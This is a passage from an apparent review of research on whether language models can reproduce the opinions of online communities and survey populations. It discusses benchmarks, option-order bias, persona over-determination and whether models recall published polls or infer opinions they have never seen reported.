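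*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) found a similar split across 6,919 subreddits. It tested 17 models, giving them a short profile of each community instead of its name. GPT-4o had written the profiles from each community's most popular posts and comments. In one task, the model read a post with about four real replies and tried to pick the one the community had preferred, as measured by votes. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 39 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy was lower for small subreddits than for popular ones, as we would expect if models learn less about communities that write less.

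In another task, GPT-4o saw a post, its replies and each reply's share of the votes, and identified the community they came from 84 per cent of the time. When Lin and Wei hid the votes, it kept 92 per cent of that accuracy, so it was mostly recognising communities by their subjects and wording. The scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and votes are a noisy guide to opinion. Still, models seem to be far better at recognising a community than at predicting what it will approve of. In the mixture formula, the first ability corresponds to judging who is writing and the second to predicting what those people think.

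Models usually reproduce a community's views more accurately when they see some of its own words. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. GPT-4o, which was not shown the forums' names, wrote multiple-choice questions from samples of both forums' comments and chose the answer that fitted each forum. Most models answered more accurately after seeing twelve examples of the community's views on the same topic than after seeing only its name. Two Claude models were the exception and did best with the name alone, which suggests that they had learned more about these communities in training.

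The best models scored about 65 per cent, while people who knew the forums scored 81 per cent. The models did well on diet and religion, where the two sides have clear doctrines, and badly on music and technology, where they differ mostly in taste. Because GPT-4o supplied the answers, the benchmark may favour models that interpret communities as GPT-4o does.

### Combining a name with training

Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) combined the two routes in *RedditPersona*. They collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about city life and sorted the users into communities in five ways, including by subreddit, by who replied to whom and by what they wrote about. For each way of sorting, they trained a small model with 3 billion parameters on comments from the ten largest communities, labeling the community in every prompt.

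Training made real comments easier for the model to predict. Its perplexity, which is lower when it predicts a text better, fell from 58 to 38 with subreddit labels, and to 45 when it trained on all the comments together without labels. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from learning how people write on these forums in general, and the rest from knowing which forum it was, though this comparison is inexact because the test comments were not identical. Sorting users by what they wrote about gave a perplexity of 49, worse than using no labels.

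A simple classifier could then tell which of ten subreddits a generated comment was meant for about 2.6 times as well as chance. But the more recognisable the communities were, the less the generated text resembled real comments overall. On MAUVE, a measure of resemblance where 1 is the best possible score, the model with subreddit labels scored 0.08 and the one without them scored 0.24. One possible reason is that the labelled model overused each forum's typical expressions. Ghaffari and colleagues also compared the generated and real comments on vocabulary, topics, sentiment and meaning. None of these measures directly tests whether the two take the same side on an issue, so we learn little about whether the model had picked up the members' opinions.

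### Where did the dissenters go?

A model can also match a community's average opinion while simulating its individual members inaccurately. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) simulated threads from the 2016 American election in two forums, r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton. They removed a real comment from the end of a thread and had GPT-4 write a replacement in the role of its author. The prompt included the thread so far and everything that person had written in the forum in 2015. The study covered 5,488 comments by 387 r/The_Donald users and 5,220 comments by 100 r/HillaryClinton users.

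GPT-4 classified 22.3 per cent of the user histories in Trump's forum and 11.0 per cent of those in Clinton's as opposed to the forum's own candidate, though it may have misread some irony. The comments that GPT-4 itself wrote for these users almost never opposed the candidate. Cirulli and colleagues then replaced the real histories with invented ones. More than half of the comments written from strongly supportive histories were supportive, but fewer than 30 per cent of those written from strongly hostile histories were hostile.

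GPT-4 therefore tended to agree with the forum even when it had direct evidence that the person it was playing disagreed. Cirulli and colleagues suggest that this may be due to its training as a helpful assistant. GPT-4 also wrote almost no violent comments. A forum simulated this way could roughly match the real forum's majority opinion but contain very few dissenting views.

The generated comments looked genuine to the researchers. But when they converted all the comments into lists of numbers that represent meaning, the real and generated ones formed separate clusters. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) describes an earlier comparison that also found lasting differences, in emotion and style, which became smaller when models were trained on real replies.

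### Whose views are in a community's text?

Even a model that reproduced a forum's text perfectly could misrepresent its members. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that, of the people who comment on Reddit in a given month, 20 per cent write 84 per cent of the comments and about half comment only once. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, cites a rule of thumb that about 90 per cent of users only read.

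When a few members write most of the comments, the text can misrepresent the community's views. In a hypothetical forum with 10,000 members, 1,000 comment. The 200 busiest write 84 per cent of the comments, and 80 per cent of them favour a new rule. Support is 50 per cent among the other 800 commenters and 40 per cent among the 9,000 members who only read. If every comment states its writer's view, 75 per cent of the comments will be in favour (0.84 × 80 + 0.16 × 50), although only 56 per cent of commenters and 42 per cent of all members favour the rule. A model trained on this text would report a large majority for a rule that most members do not favour.

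Votes add a second distortion. CARE compares models with the most upvoted replies rather than a random sample of what members wrote, so a simulated comment could be typical of the forum and still count as a miss. Lin and Wei had to estimate the numbers of upvotes and downvotes because Reddit publishes only the difference between them. A reply with 10 votes for and 5 against has the same score as one with 100 for and 95 against, although the second is far more divisive.

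Moderation can remove opinions. If moderators delete every post that questions a forum's main belief, the remaining text will look unanimous and give a model trained on it no evidence that some members disagree. Researchers' data cleaning can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues left out comments that moderators had acted on, and Feng and colleagues removed posts that a classifier judged hateful. Lin and Wei suggest that future work use moderation records, which would at least show what each community does not tolerate.

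None of these Reddit studies made the obvious check of surveying the members. *Modeling the Hive Mind* (2024) points out that surveys are slow and expensive, especially for hard-to-reach groups, and that online communities don't correspond neatly to the demographic groups pollsters use. CommunityLM was compared with a survey, but the survey covered the parties' supporters in general, not the Twitter users whose posts it learned from. Both of its models gave a very high rating to Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic nomination in 2020, and so did the simple search of real tweets. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of people who use Twitter.

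## Could the match be produced by the way it is measured?

Researchers comparing a model with a group of people must choose which questions to ask, how to read the model's answers, and how to measure the difference between those answers and the group's. Cummins's re-runs of the Brigham Young study showed how much such choices can change a result. These choices can also make a model appear to match a group it has learned nothing about. The model may be responding to a question's layout rather than its content, or the prompt may contain so much information about the respondent that the model has little to add.

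### A preference for the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested the effect of layout in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to answer 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The questions covered subjects such as sex, education, health insurance and income. Each prompt contained one question and its lettered options but no description of a person. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they used the rescaled probabilities of the answer letters.

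People's answers split much more evenly on some of these questions than on others. For example, there are about as many men as women, but few people have given birth in the past year. But each base model spread its answers about as evenly on one question as on any other, and larger models spread theirs more evenly than smaller ones.

The main cause was that the models preferred whichever option carried the letter A. The researchers illustrate this with the question of whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months:

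| Order of the options | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | "Yes" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, B. No | 0.82 | 0.11 | 88% |
| A. No, B. Yes | 0.80 | 0.15 | 16% |
| Average of the two orders | 0.81 | 0.13 | 52% |

With "yes" first, the model seems to describe a population in which nearly everyone has just had a baby. The researchers measure the preference by averaging over all orders and comparing the share of answers that go to A with the share an unbiased model would give it:

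A-bias = p(A) − 1/k

Here k is the number of options, and p(A) is the average share after rescaling. In the example, the bias is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. All the models had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. It persisted when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list, so it differs from people's tendency to favour the first option they read.

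Pollsters deal with order effects by shuffling the options and averaging the results. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did the same, the base models' answers came out almost evenly spread on every question, regardless of model size. A model can answer confidently each time and still produce an even average, as in the example, where its two answers contradict each other. Post-trained models departed further from an even spread, but usually not in the direction of the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was nearer to it than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

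An earlier version of *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* also had models fill in the whole questionnaire many times, with their previous answers in view. A classifier could tell the resulting records from real census records at least 97 per cent of the time for models with up to 70 billion parameters, and 92 per cent of the time for GPT-4.

Option order still changes some answers from newer models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen and colleagues reversed the options on General Social Survey questions. This changed 9.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10.8 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's, whereas running the same prompt twice changed 1.1 and 2.6 per cent. On the World Values Survey, the reversal changed 14.3 and 22.6 per cent. The direction of the bias varies, and the small model in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* favoured later options.

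Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models can still strongly favour one answer. It also cites work in which models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas human survey respondents tend to agree. According to *GYROval* (2026), neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step removes order bias. Researchers who receive only text from a model therefore have to shuffle the options themselves.

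### How an uninformed model can look representative

Suppose a model answers 50/50 whatever the question. Its total variation distance will be 0.02 from a group that splits 52/48 and 0.40 from a group that splits 90/10, so it will seem to represent the first group very well and the second badly, even though it has learned nothing about either. A researcher who saw only the distances might conclude that members of the evenly split group had written more of the training text.

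Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used. One set covered about 1,500 questions and 60 American demographic groups, and the other about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. In both, the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the closer the models seemed to be to that group. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, and that models poorly reflected the views of widowed people and people aged 65 and over. Within their categories, the groups that seemed well represented had the most even answers, and those that seemed poorly represented had the least even. The same illusion put Mongolia second in the ranking by Liu and colleagues.

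This is a strong objection to ranking groups by their distance from a model that has been given no description of a person. It applies much less to silicon samples, where the researcher changes the description and looks for a change in the answers. GPT-3 matched 97 per cent of strong partisans' votes, which a model that always answers 50/50 could not have done, because strong Democrats and strong Republicans vote in opposite ways.

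The census result also does not prove that the models had learned nothing about American households. Reading option probabilities can create a false match, but it can also hide what a model knows, as in the coin-flip test by Meister and colleagues.

### Machine bias

In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to opinion polls with people's answers. They found that the models' answers on each topic had a strong bias and too little variation, and that the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. They rejected both the common view that a model's answers represent the population and the common view that they reflect the biases of a particular social group. In the preprint, they describe each question's answers as covering only a small region of "social space", and a different region each time.

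Answers that vary little will usually fall close to some group's average, but the group may differ from topic to topic. A model might answer like pensioners on taxes, like students on immigration and like farmers on climate policy. A researcher who asked only about taxes would conclude that the model had learned the opinions of pensioners. A match on a few questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a group's opinions, unless it also matches the same group on unrelated topics.

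The finding that answers are evenly spread is compatible with the finding that they vary little. The even spread comes largely from averaging over different orders of the options, and a model can give nearly the same answer every time if the order stays fixed.

A bias that changes with the topic also does not rule out author inference. The people who write about taxes online differ from those who write about immigration. If a model predicted what the usual writers on each topic would say, its bias would change from topic to topic. That bias could look random to anyone who did not know who wrote the training text.

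### How much does the prompt give away?

A description of a respondent sometimes contains part of the answer. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), the descriptions include a values index calculated partly from answers to two of the test questions. One of these is whether men make better political leaders than women. A model could do well on that question by using the index to infer the answer. In the Brigham Young study, a respondent's party label similarly gave away part of the answer about how they voted.

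Similar wording can help even when the prompt does not contain the answer. *LLMs as survey respondents* gave three models some of a person's answers to a questionnaire about vehicles and had them predict the rest. It compared the models with a simple program that chose whichever answer was closest in meaning to one the person had already given. On a survey about automated vehicles, the models always did better than the program. On a survey about light electric vehicles, they did no better than the program when they received only about 20 per cent of a person's answers. Only the automated vehicle data are public, so the models may have done better on that survey partly because they had seen the answers in training.

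*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes a problem that arises even when the description does not contain the answer. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one person in the European Social Survey, and compared each one's answers to 15 attitude questions with the real person's answers. If people with the same description always agreed, the description would account for all of the variation in their answers. It accounted for 19 per cent of the variation among the real respondents, but 70 per cent among those simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 per cent among those simulated by GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the description determines a model's answer much more than it determines a real person's.

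Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in the General Social Survey. Their prompts gave the models both party and political views. Political views accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers.

Over-determination helps explain why averages can match when individual answers do not. Suchecki and Florès used the human data to estimate the typical answer for each profile. By this measure, the simulated answers were more typical than the real ones, correlating with the estimate at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for the real respondents' answers.

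The models also tended to rely on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. Personal values, which are often close to opinions themselves, accounted for more than half of the predictable variation for Gemini and about 70 per cent for GPT-5-mini, compared with roughly a third for people. When the researchers removed the most influential attribute from the prompt, the next one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

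### Demographics or earlier opinions?

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, compared how much demographic facts and a person's earlier opinions help a model predict that person's views. Nine small open-weight models predicted whether 5,775 users of Debate.org agreed with various statements. The researchers removed earlier opinions that were too similar to the one the model had to predict. The table gives the average F1 score; random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

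| Information about the user | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Demographics | 56.0% |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5% |
| Both | 57.8% |

Demographics seem to be almost as useful as earlier opinions, but in this study they included political and religious ideology, with values such as "Libertarian" and "Agnostic" that are close to being opinions themselves. The demographics worked best for politics and religion, where earlier opinions added little. Earlier opinions were much more useful for subjects such as cars and travel, on which few people have a recognised ideology.

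Giving a model people's opinions also helps it reproduce more complicated patterns. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated people built from demographics alone reproduced the main effects in the human data. Only those built with real survey answers also reproduced effects that depended on three variables in combination.

In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, which left out party, the descriptions of 3,880 Czech survey participants contained ten facts, such as age, education, region and household income. Two of them, the person's view of their own living standard and their interest in politics, were attitudes, but none was a political position. For each participant, the model gave a probability of voting and a probability for each party. The researchers multiplied the two and added up the results:

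votes for a party = Σ p(votes) · p(party | votes)

The sum includes all participants. When the totals were converted to percentages, the best models were off by an average of about 2.5 points per party, about as close as good pre-election polls.

The election took place in 2021, before the models' training text ended, and GPT-4.1 was off by only 0.5 points when the researchers simply asked it for the result. The national match therefore does not show that the model built the result from the profiles. The differences between profiles are better evidence that the models had learned how background relates to votes, because a model that had learned only the national result would have no basis for predicting different votes for graduates and people who left school early.

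### Simple predictors as a yardstick

Statistical predictors given the same facts as a language model show how much those facts can reveal. Chen and colleagues trained several predictors on half of the real respondents and tested them on people from the other half. On the General Social Survey, no language model beat the lookup table described in the first section, but logistic regression, a standard method that weighs each trait separately, did. It was right 62.2 per cent of the time.

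The models did much worse on 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The lookup table was right about 39 per cent of the time and the models 17 to 28 per cent, while random guessing would be right about 15 per cent. The lookup table still did better when near misses got partial credit. In the European data of Suchecki and Florès, the statistical estimate correlated with individuals' answers at 0.44, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

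This comparison is demanding, because the statistical predictors learn from thousands of real answers to the same questions and the language models receive none. A language model that loses to them captures how traits relate to opinions less accurately than a large survey does, but it may still capture some of that relationship. However, *Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that even small, unrepresentative samples of people often gave more accurate results than model-generated data.

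Some evidence also suggests that language models add information beyond the survey data. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reports that Miranda and Balbi reconstructed distributions of answers better by combining a language model with statistical methods than by using either alone. Their test, described in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), used questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies and random forests, which make predictions by combining many decision trees. If the language model contributed nothing beyond the survey data, adding it should not have helped.

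### Free text and gaps between groups

Researchers can avoid the bias towards option letters by not offering any options, as Argyle and colleagues did for votes and Jiang and colleagues did in *CommunityLM*. Free text has its own difficulties, since someone has to sort the answers into categories. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), option order affected all the models on closed questions. On open questions, between 41 and 123 of each model's 3,160 answers were refusals or did not fit any option before the researchers had the models reason first. That is under 4 per cent, a modest price for removing the order effect. (Free text also gives different results for base and post-trained models, as a later section explains.)

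Another safeguard is to check whether the model predicts the gaps between groups. In the hypothetical town, support for Sunday opening was 40 per cent among churchgoers and 80 per cent among everyone else, a gap of 40 points. A model that ignores the description of the group predicts no gap. A model biased towards "yes" by 10 points for every group predicts 50 and 90 per cent, which is still a gap of 40 points because the shared bias cancels out.

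*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) argues for testing the difference between groups as well as each group's average. Measurement biases seem to be partly shared across groups. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, every subgroup's average answer was higher when the options were in their original order than when they were reversed.

A model can get the direction of a gap between groups right and still make the gap far too large. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap was 2.3 times the human one on the General Social Survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. On whether people or the government should be responsible for providing for everyone, real education groups differed by less than 5 points, while the model's answers for those groups differed by 74. A preference for one answer letter that is the same for every group cannot produce a distortion this large.

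### Which findings survive?

When a model is given no description of a group, the distance between its answers and the group's is not enough to show that it represents that group. A close match on a question where the group is evenly divided is not good evidence either. The objections about option letters and even splits do not undermine GPT-3's success at predicting votes. Some of that success remained when party and ideology were left out of the prompt, and the objection that the prompt gives the answer away largely does not apply to that part.

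The CommunityLM result is also hard to explain as an artefact, because its two models differed only in whose tweets they were trained on. Changing one label in the prompt is a similar test for a general model. Suchecki and Florès report that when C. Wang added the name of the country to descriptions based on the European Social Survey, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages rose from −0.03 to 0.52. A fixed preference for one answer letter, or an even split across the answers, would have affected all the countries alike, so the model must have learned something about how their opinions differ.

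## Does the model repeat published polls or infer opinions it has never seen reported?

A model may have learned about opinion in a country from people there writing about their own views, or from published polls. If it can only repeat polls, it can't estimate opinion on a question that nobody has polled.

### Why the two are hard to tell apart

Poll results can enter training text through the tables that survey organisations publish, newspaper reports of the headline figures, and years of later discussion by academics and columnists. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, counted 17,828 national surveys of American adults, with 643,283 questions, in the Roper Center's archive, which goes back to 1935. Models retain some published figures. GPT-4.1, for example, gave the result of the 2021 Czech election almost exactly.

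Even when a poll came out after a model's training, the model may predict it by repeating older results, because pollsters reuse their questions and opinions usually change slowly. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, tested a model on surveys conducted after the release of the base model it was built on. About 85 per cent of the data came from questions that had also appeared in earlier surveys. A simple rule was more accurate than Imam's model. It took the new national result and added each group's last published difference from the national result.

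A better test uses a question without any published answers. Suppose the first section's hypothetical town considers letting delivery robots work on Sundays, and nobody has polled this. A model that only repeats published figures has no basis for predicting a different answer for churchgoers than for everyone else. A model that has learned why churchgoers oppose Sunday opening should predict that they will oppose the robots too. Between these two cases, a model could recall a poll on Sunday opening and apply its result to robots. This takes some generalisation, but all its information about churchgoers would still come from a poll.

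### Predicting the divide over COVID-19

GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, about three months before COVID-19 reached the United States. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3 to test whether the split between liberals and conservatives over the pandemic was predictable from what people had written before it.

Each prompt began by describing the speaker as either a strong conservative who was a lifelong Republican and had voted for Trump, or a strong liberal who was a lifelong Democrat and had voted for Clinton. It then said that a new coronavirus had caused a pandemic, introduced one of 49 issues, such as whether face masks should be optional or mandatory, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "I believe this is a". With variations in wording, there were 179 questions. The researchers collected 500 completions of each question for each speaker,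 179,000 in all. They used a program to measure whether each completion was closer in meaning to "good idea" or "bad idea" (or another suitable pair of phrases). They counted a prediction as correct if the liberal and conservative completions differed in the same direction as liberals and conservatives did in real surveys during the pandemic.

GPT-3 got the direction right in 84 per cent of cases. Its simulated liberals were more likely to say they would get vaccinated and wear a mask, and to support business closures and mandates for vaccines and masks. Its simulated conservatives were more likely to want to leave these decisions to individuals. GPT-3 could not have been recalling COVID-19 polls, because its training data contained none. This is also a better test than predicting votes in the 2020 election, because one of the candidates had already run in 2016.

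The result is less impressive if many of the questions were variations on one theme. Someone who knew only that liberals tend to favour government action and conservatives personal choice would have predicted most of the answers about mandates and lockdowns. Some questions also reversed others, such as those about introducing a mask mandate and ending one, so they were not independent tests.

But it wasn't obvious in 2019 that this rule would apply. Kozlowski and colleagues cite research in political psychology that links conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, which suggests that conservatives would want stricter measures. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and liberals had a history of distrusting vaccines made by large drug companies. GPT-3 mostly predicted the divide that later appeared, although its training text contained material that supported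 the opposite one.

GPT-3's mistakes also look like inference from older material. It wrongly made simulated conservatives more likely than simulated liberals to call the virus dangerous and to support requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants. When the researchers had GPT-3 continue with "This is because", some simulated conservatives said they feared the virus because it was a foreign biological weapon, while some simulated liberals said they were unafraid because they trusted scientists and the government. Liberals' trust in these institutions had helped GPT-3 correctly predict that they would get vaccinated, but here it may have led to the wrong answer. Kozlowski and colleagues point out, though, that the reasons a model gives aren't necessarily what produced its answer.

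The test shows only which side was more favourable, not by how much. Each prompt also made the speaker's politics fairly clear by including an ideology, a party, a vote and a description of the other party as a disaster for the country. Leaving out the vote usually made the differences smaller but rarely removed them.

### Unpublished experiments

A result can also be missing from the training text because the researchers had not yet released it. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, uses 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In these experiments, participants see different messages or descriptions and then answer the same questions. The effect of a message is the difference it makes to the average answer. The team prompted GPT-4 to simulate participants in each condition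 and calculated the effects from its answers.

GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results across 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. If it had relied on recalling the results, its predictions should have been clearly worse for these studies.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a later version published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions again correlated highly with the results of studies that were neither published nor publicly posted by its training cutoff. The paper reports that well-known open-weight models also predicted results accurately. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of human participants. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, its correlations were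 lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects much less accurately. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who was not involved in the study, notes that its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. A correlation does not detect this kind of error. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1.

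Even an unpublished experiment may resemble published ones, because social scientists often test variations on earlier studies. GPT-4's training data could therefore have included dozens of similar messages and their effects. As in the Microsoft study, the correlations mostly concern effects on people in general, not differences between groups. According to Bickley, GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, though somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

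In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had models forecast the effects in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions, rather than emulate its participants. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

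### Missing answers and missing questions

Kim and Lee separated three tasks that researchers often group together as predicting missing opinions. They used 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey, which 68,846 Americans answered between 1972 and 2021. No one answered all the questions, and most appeared in only one or two years.

Kim and Lee's system combines a language model with survey data. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, converts the text of each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The system also learns a list for each respondent and each survey year from the survey answers. Another network combines the three lists to estimate the probability that a given respondent would agree with a given statement in a given year. During training, they hid different parts of the data and had the system fill them in.

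AUC measures how well the system predicts individuals' answers. It is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen person who agreed above a randomly chosen person who did not, so random guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns of the table compare the predicted and real percentages of people who agreed.

| Hidden during training | AUC | Correlation | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
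| Some people's answers to a question | 0.868 | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| Everyone's answers to a question in some years | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| Everyone's answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

The system was therefore very good at filling in a missing year but much worse at predicting answers to a question it had no data on. Only 34.3 per cent of its estimates for such questions were within 10 points of the actual figure.

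The estimates for missing years also agreed with independent polls. Kim and Lee found 624 cases in the Roper archive where another organisation had asked a question in a year when the General Social Survey had not. The rank correlation between the estimates and these polls was 0.79. This is about as high as could be expected, because the General Social Survey's own results had a rank correlation of only 0.82 with other polls that asked the same question in the same year. The system also reproduced the gradual rise in support for same-sex marriage from 1992, although its survey data on this question began only in 2006.

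Alpaca probably didn't achieve this success by recalling particular polls. It received the text of the question but not the year, so it could not have recalled a result for 1996, say. Performance also held up when Kim and Lee removed whole blocks of related questions, or the 50 questions most closely correlated with the one they were predicting. Because the information about years and people came from the survey answers, the success with missing years is better evidence of the regularity of public opinion than of what a model learns from internet text.

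The unasked questions are more informative about language models, because the system had to work out from the wording alone how a new question related to the others. RoBERTa, the smallest of the three language models tested, scored 0.573, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.661 for GPT-J and 0.701 for Alpaca. Many results from the General Social Survey were public long before these models existed. Only 17.5 per cent of the estimates made with Alpaca came within 5 points, and more should have if its representation of a question had included the published result. But a small model may not have retained these results, and even if it had, this design might not have revealed them.

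Kim and Lee also tried GPT-4o without training it on the survey, giving it a person's demographics and answers to the ten most closely related questions. It predicted 70.3 per cent of the answers to the target question correctly. Their own system got 67.2 per cent when it had no data on that question. Both figures come from the 2018 survey, and GPT-4o's training data could have included text about that survey.

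The vehicle surveys in the previous section suggested that a model can sometimes predict a new answer from related ones just by matching questions with similar meanings. This may partly explain a result reported in TechRadar's news article *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026), which describes a study in which GPT-4 made its predictions months before anyone had answered the questions. Ma and Powell addressed this problem in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* by collecting new data on a wide range of attitudes. GPT-4o reproduced the correlations between pairs of attitudes, including pairs on quite different subjects. Matching similar questions cannot account for the correlations across different subjects, so GPT-4o must have learned which opinions tend to go together.

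### Questions from December 2025

In December 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers, and had a language model predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* concludes that synthetic samples fail on both political and non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

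On several questions, the synthetic answers were badly wrong. All the simulated people called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in today's job market, compared with 43 per cent of the real ones. A quarter of real people said they unplugged from all their devices for at least an hour every day, and another 16 per cent said they never did, but no simulated person gave either answer. On these two questions and one about access to healthcare, the total variation distance between the real and simulated answers was about 0.5 to 0.6, whereas spreading the answers evenly over the options would have given about 0.3 or less.

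The gaps between groups were no better. The table shows the share of people who said it was "always" or "usually" easy to get the healthcare they needed.

| Household income | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 73% | 0% |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 77% | 35% |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 85% | 88% |
| Over $150,000 | 84% | 96% |

The model correctly predicted that richer people find it easier to get healthcare, but it exaggerated the gap between the lowest and highest incomes from 11 points to 96. It also reversed a party difference on unplugging from devices. Among real respondents, 31 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans said that they rarely unplugged, while the synthetic figures were 7 and 47 per cent.

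These errors look more like inference from a crude generalisation about income than recall, since no published poll is likely to have found that nobody on a low income can usually get healthcare easily. Failure on new questions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model can only repeat polls. It may be inferring answers badly, or the way of asking may hide what it has learned. Verasight's synthetic answers clustered on one or two options, and the same happened in many of the earlier studies, on both old and new questions.

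### Training on polls alone

Imam took the opposite approach and deliberately trained a model on published polls. The training data contained more than 12 million answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. Imam has released neither the model nor its training data, so other researchers cannot repeat the work exactly. Imam also founded Bineric AI, which is developing a commercial simulation platform based on the model.

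The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how a particular group, such as women or people in a certain age band, departs from it. Imam compared it with a statistical model that does not use the subject of the question at all:

group's share ≈ national share + group's usual gap

The statistical model takes the usual gap between a group and the whole population from earlier questions with the same answer format. If young people in a country usually choose "strongly agree" 4 percentage points less often than the whole population, and 30 per cent of the population chooses it on a new question, the statistical model predicts 26 per cent for young people.

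This simple rule got the direction right for 76.8 per cent of the 382 group differences that were too large to be sampling noise. Imam's model scored 84.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 scored between 79.3 and 82.9 per cent, depending on the prompt. The Claude models lost points mainly because they often gave a group exactly the national figure, which counted as half right. Chance could explain the difference between their scores and that of Imam's model.

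The 77 per cent is a reason for caution about tests that score only direction, because groups have such regular answering habits that a formula can predict most of their differences without any information about what the question means. Kozlowski and colleagues' 84 per cent comes from a different kind of test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but it should also be compared with the result of a simple rule.

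The general models predicted answers to new questions more accurately than Imam's model. Their total variation distances were 0.033 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.037 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.047 for Imam's model. All three distances are low because the models were given the national result to start from. On several surveys of a kind it had not trained on, Imam's model did slightly worse than repeating the national figure for every group. Training on millions of poll results was therefore not enough for it to predict group differences reliably on unfamiliar surveys.

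Claude may have succeeded by inferring opinions from its much broader training, but its training data could also have included the published results. The questions were new only in the sense that their wording did not appear in the training data for Imam's model. Imam also could not rule out that the base model's pretraining data included most of the test surveys.

One way around this problem is to vary the information in the prompt. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) had four models estimate, for 125 countries, how much support for climate action people believed there was, and added facts about each country to the prompt in stages. Claude's and Llama's estimates improved as the prompt grew, but GPT's and Gemini's got worse at one stage because they gave too much weight to people's own willingness to contribute. If a model were only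 repeating a stored figure, its estimates would not have changed, so all four must have worked out at least part of the answer.

### Inference from what?

The COVID-19 results and the unpublished experiments are strong evidence that models do more than repeat published figures. They can apply general patterns, such as the link between conservatism and distrust of government mandates, to cases that their training text did not cover. They predict the direction of a difference much better than its size, and probably do best when a new issue divides people along existing lines, as mask mandates did. *Scaling LLMs Improves Social Simulation Fidelity in Most Cases*, Feedbagel's summary of a comparison of 85 models trained on web text, reports that larger models were better at most kinds of simulation, but that forecasting opinion over time improved more slowly with size.

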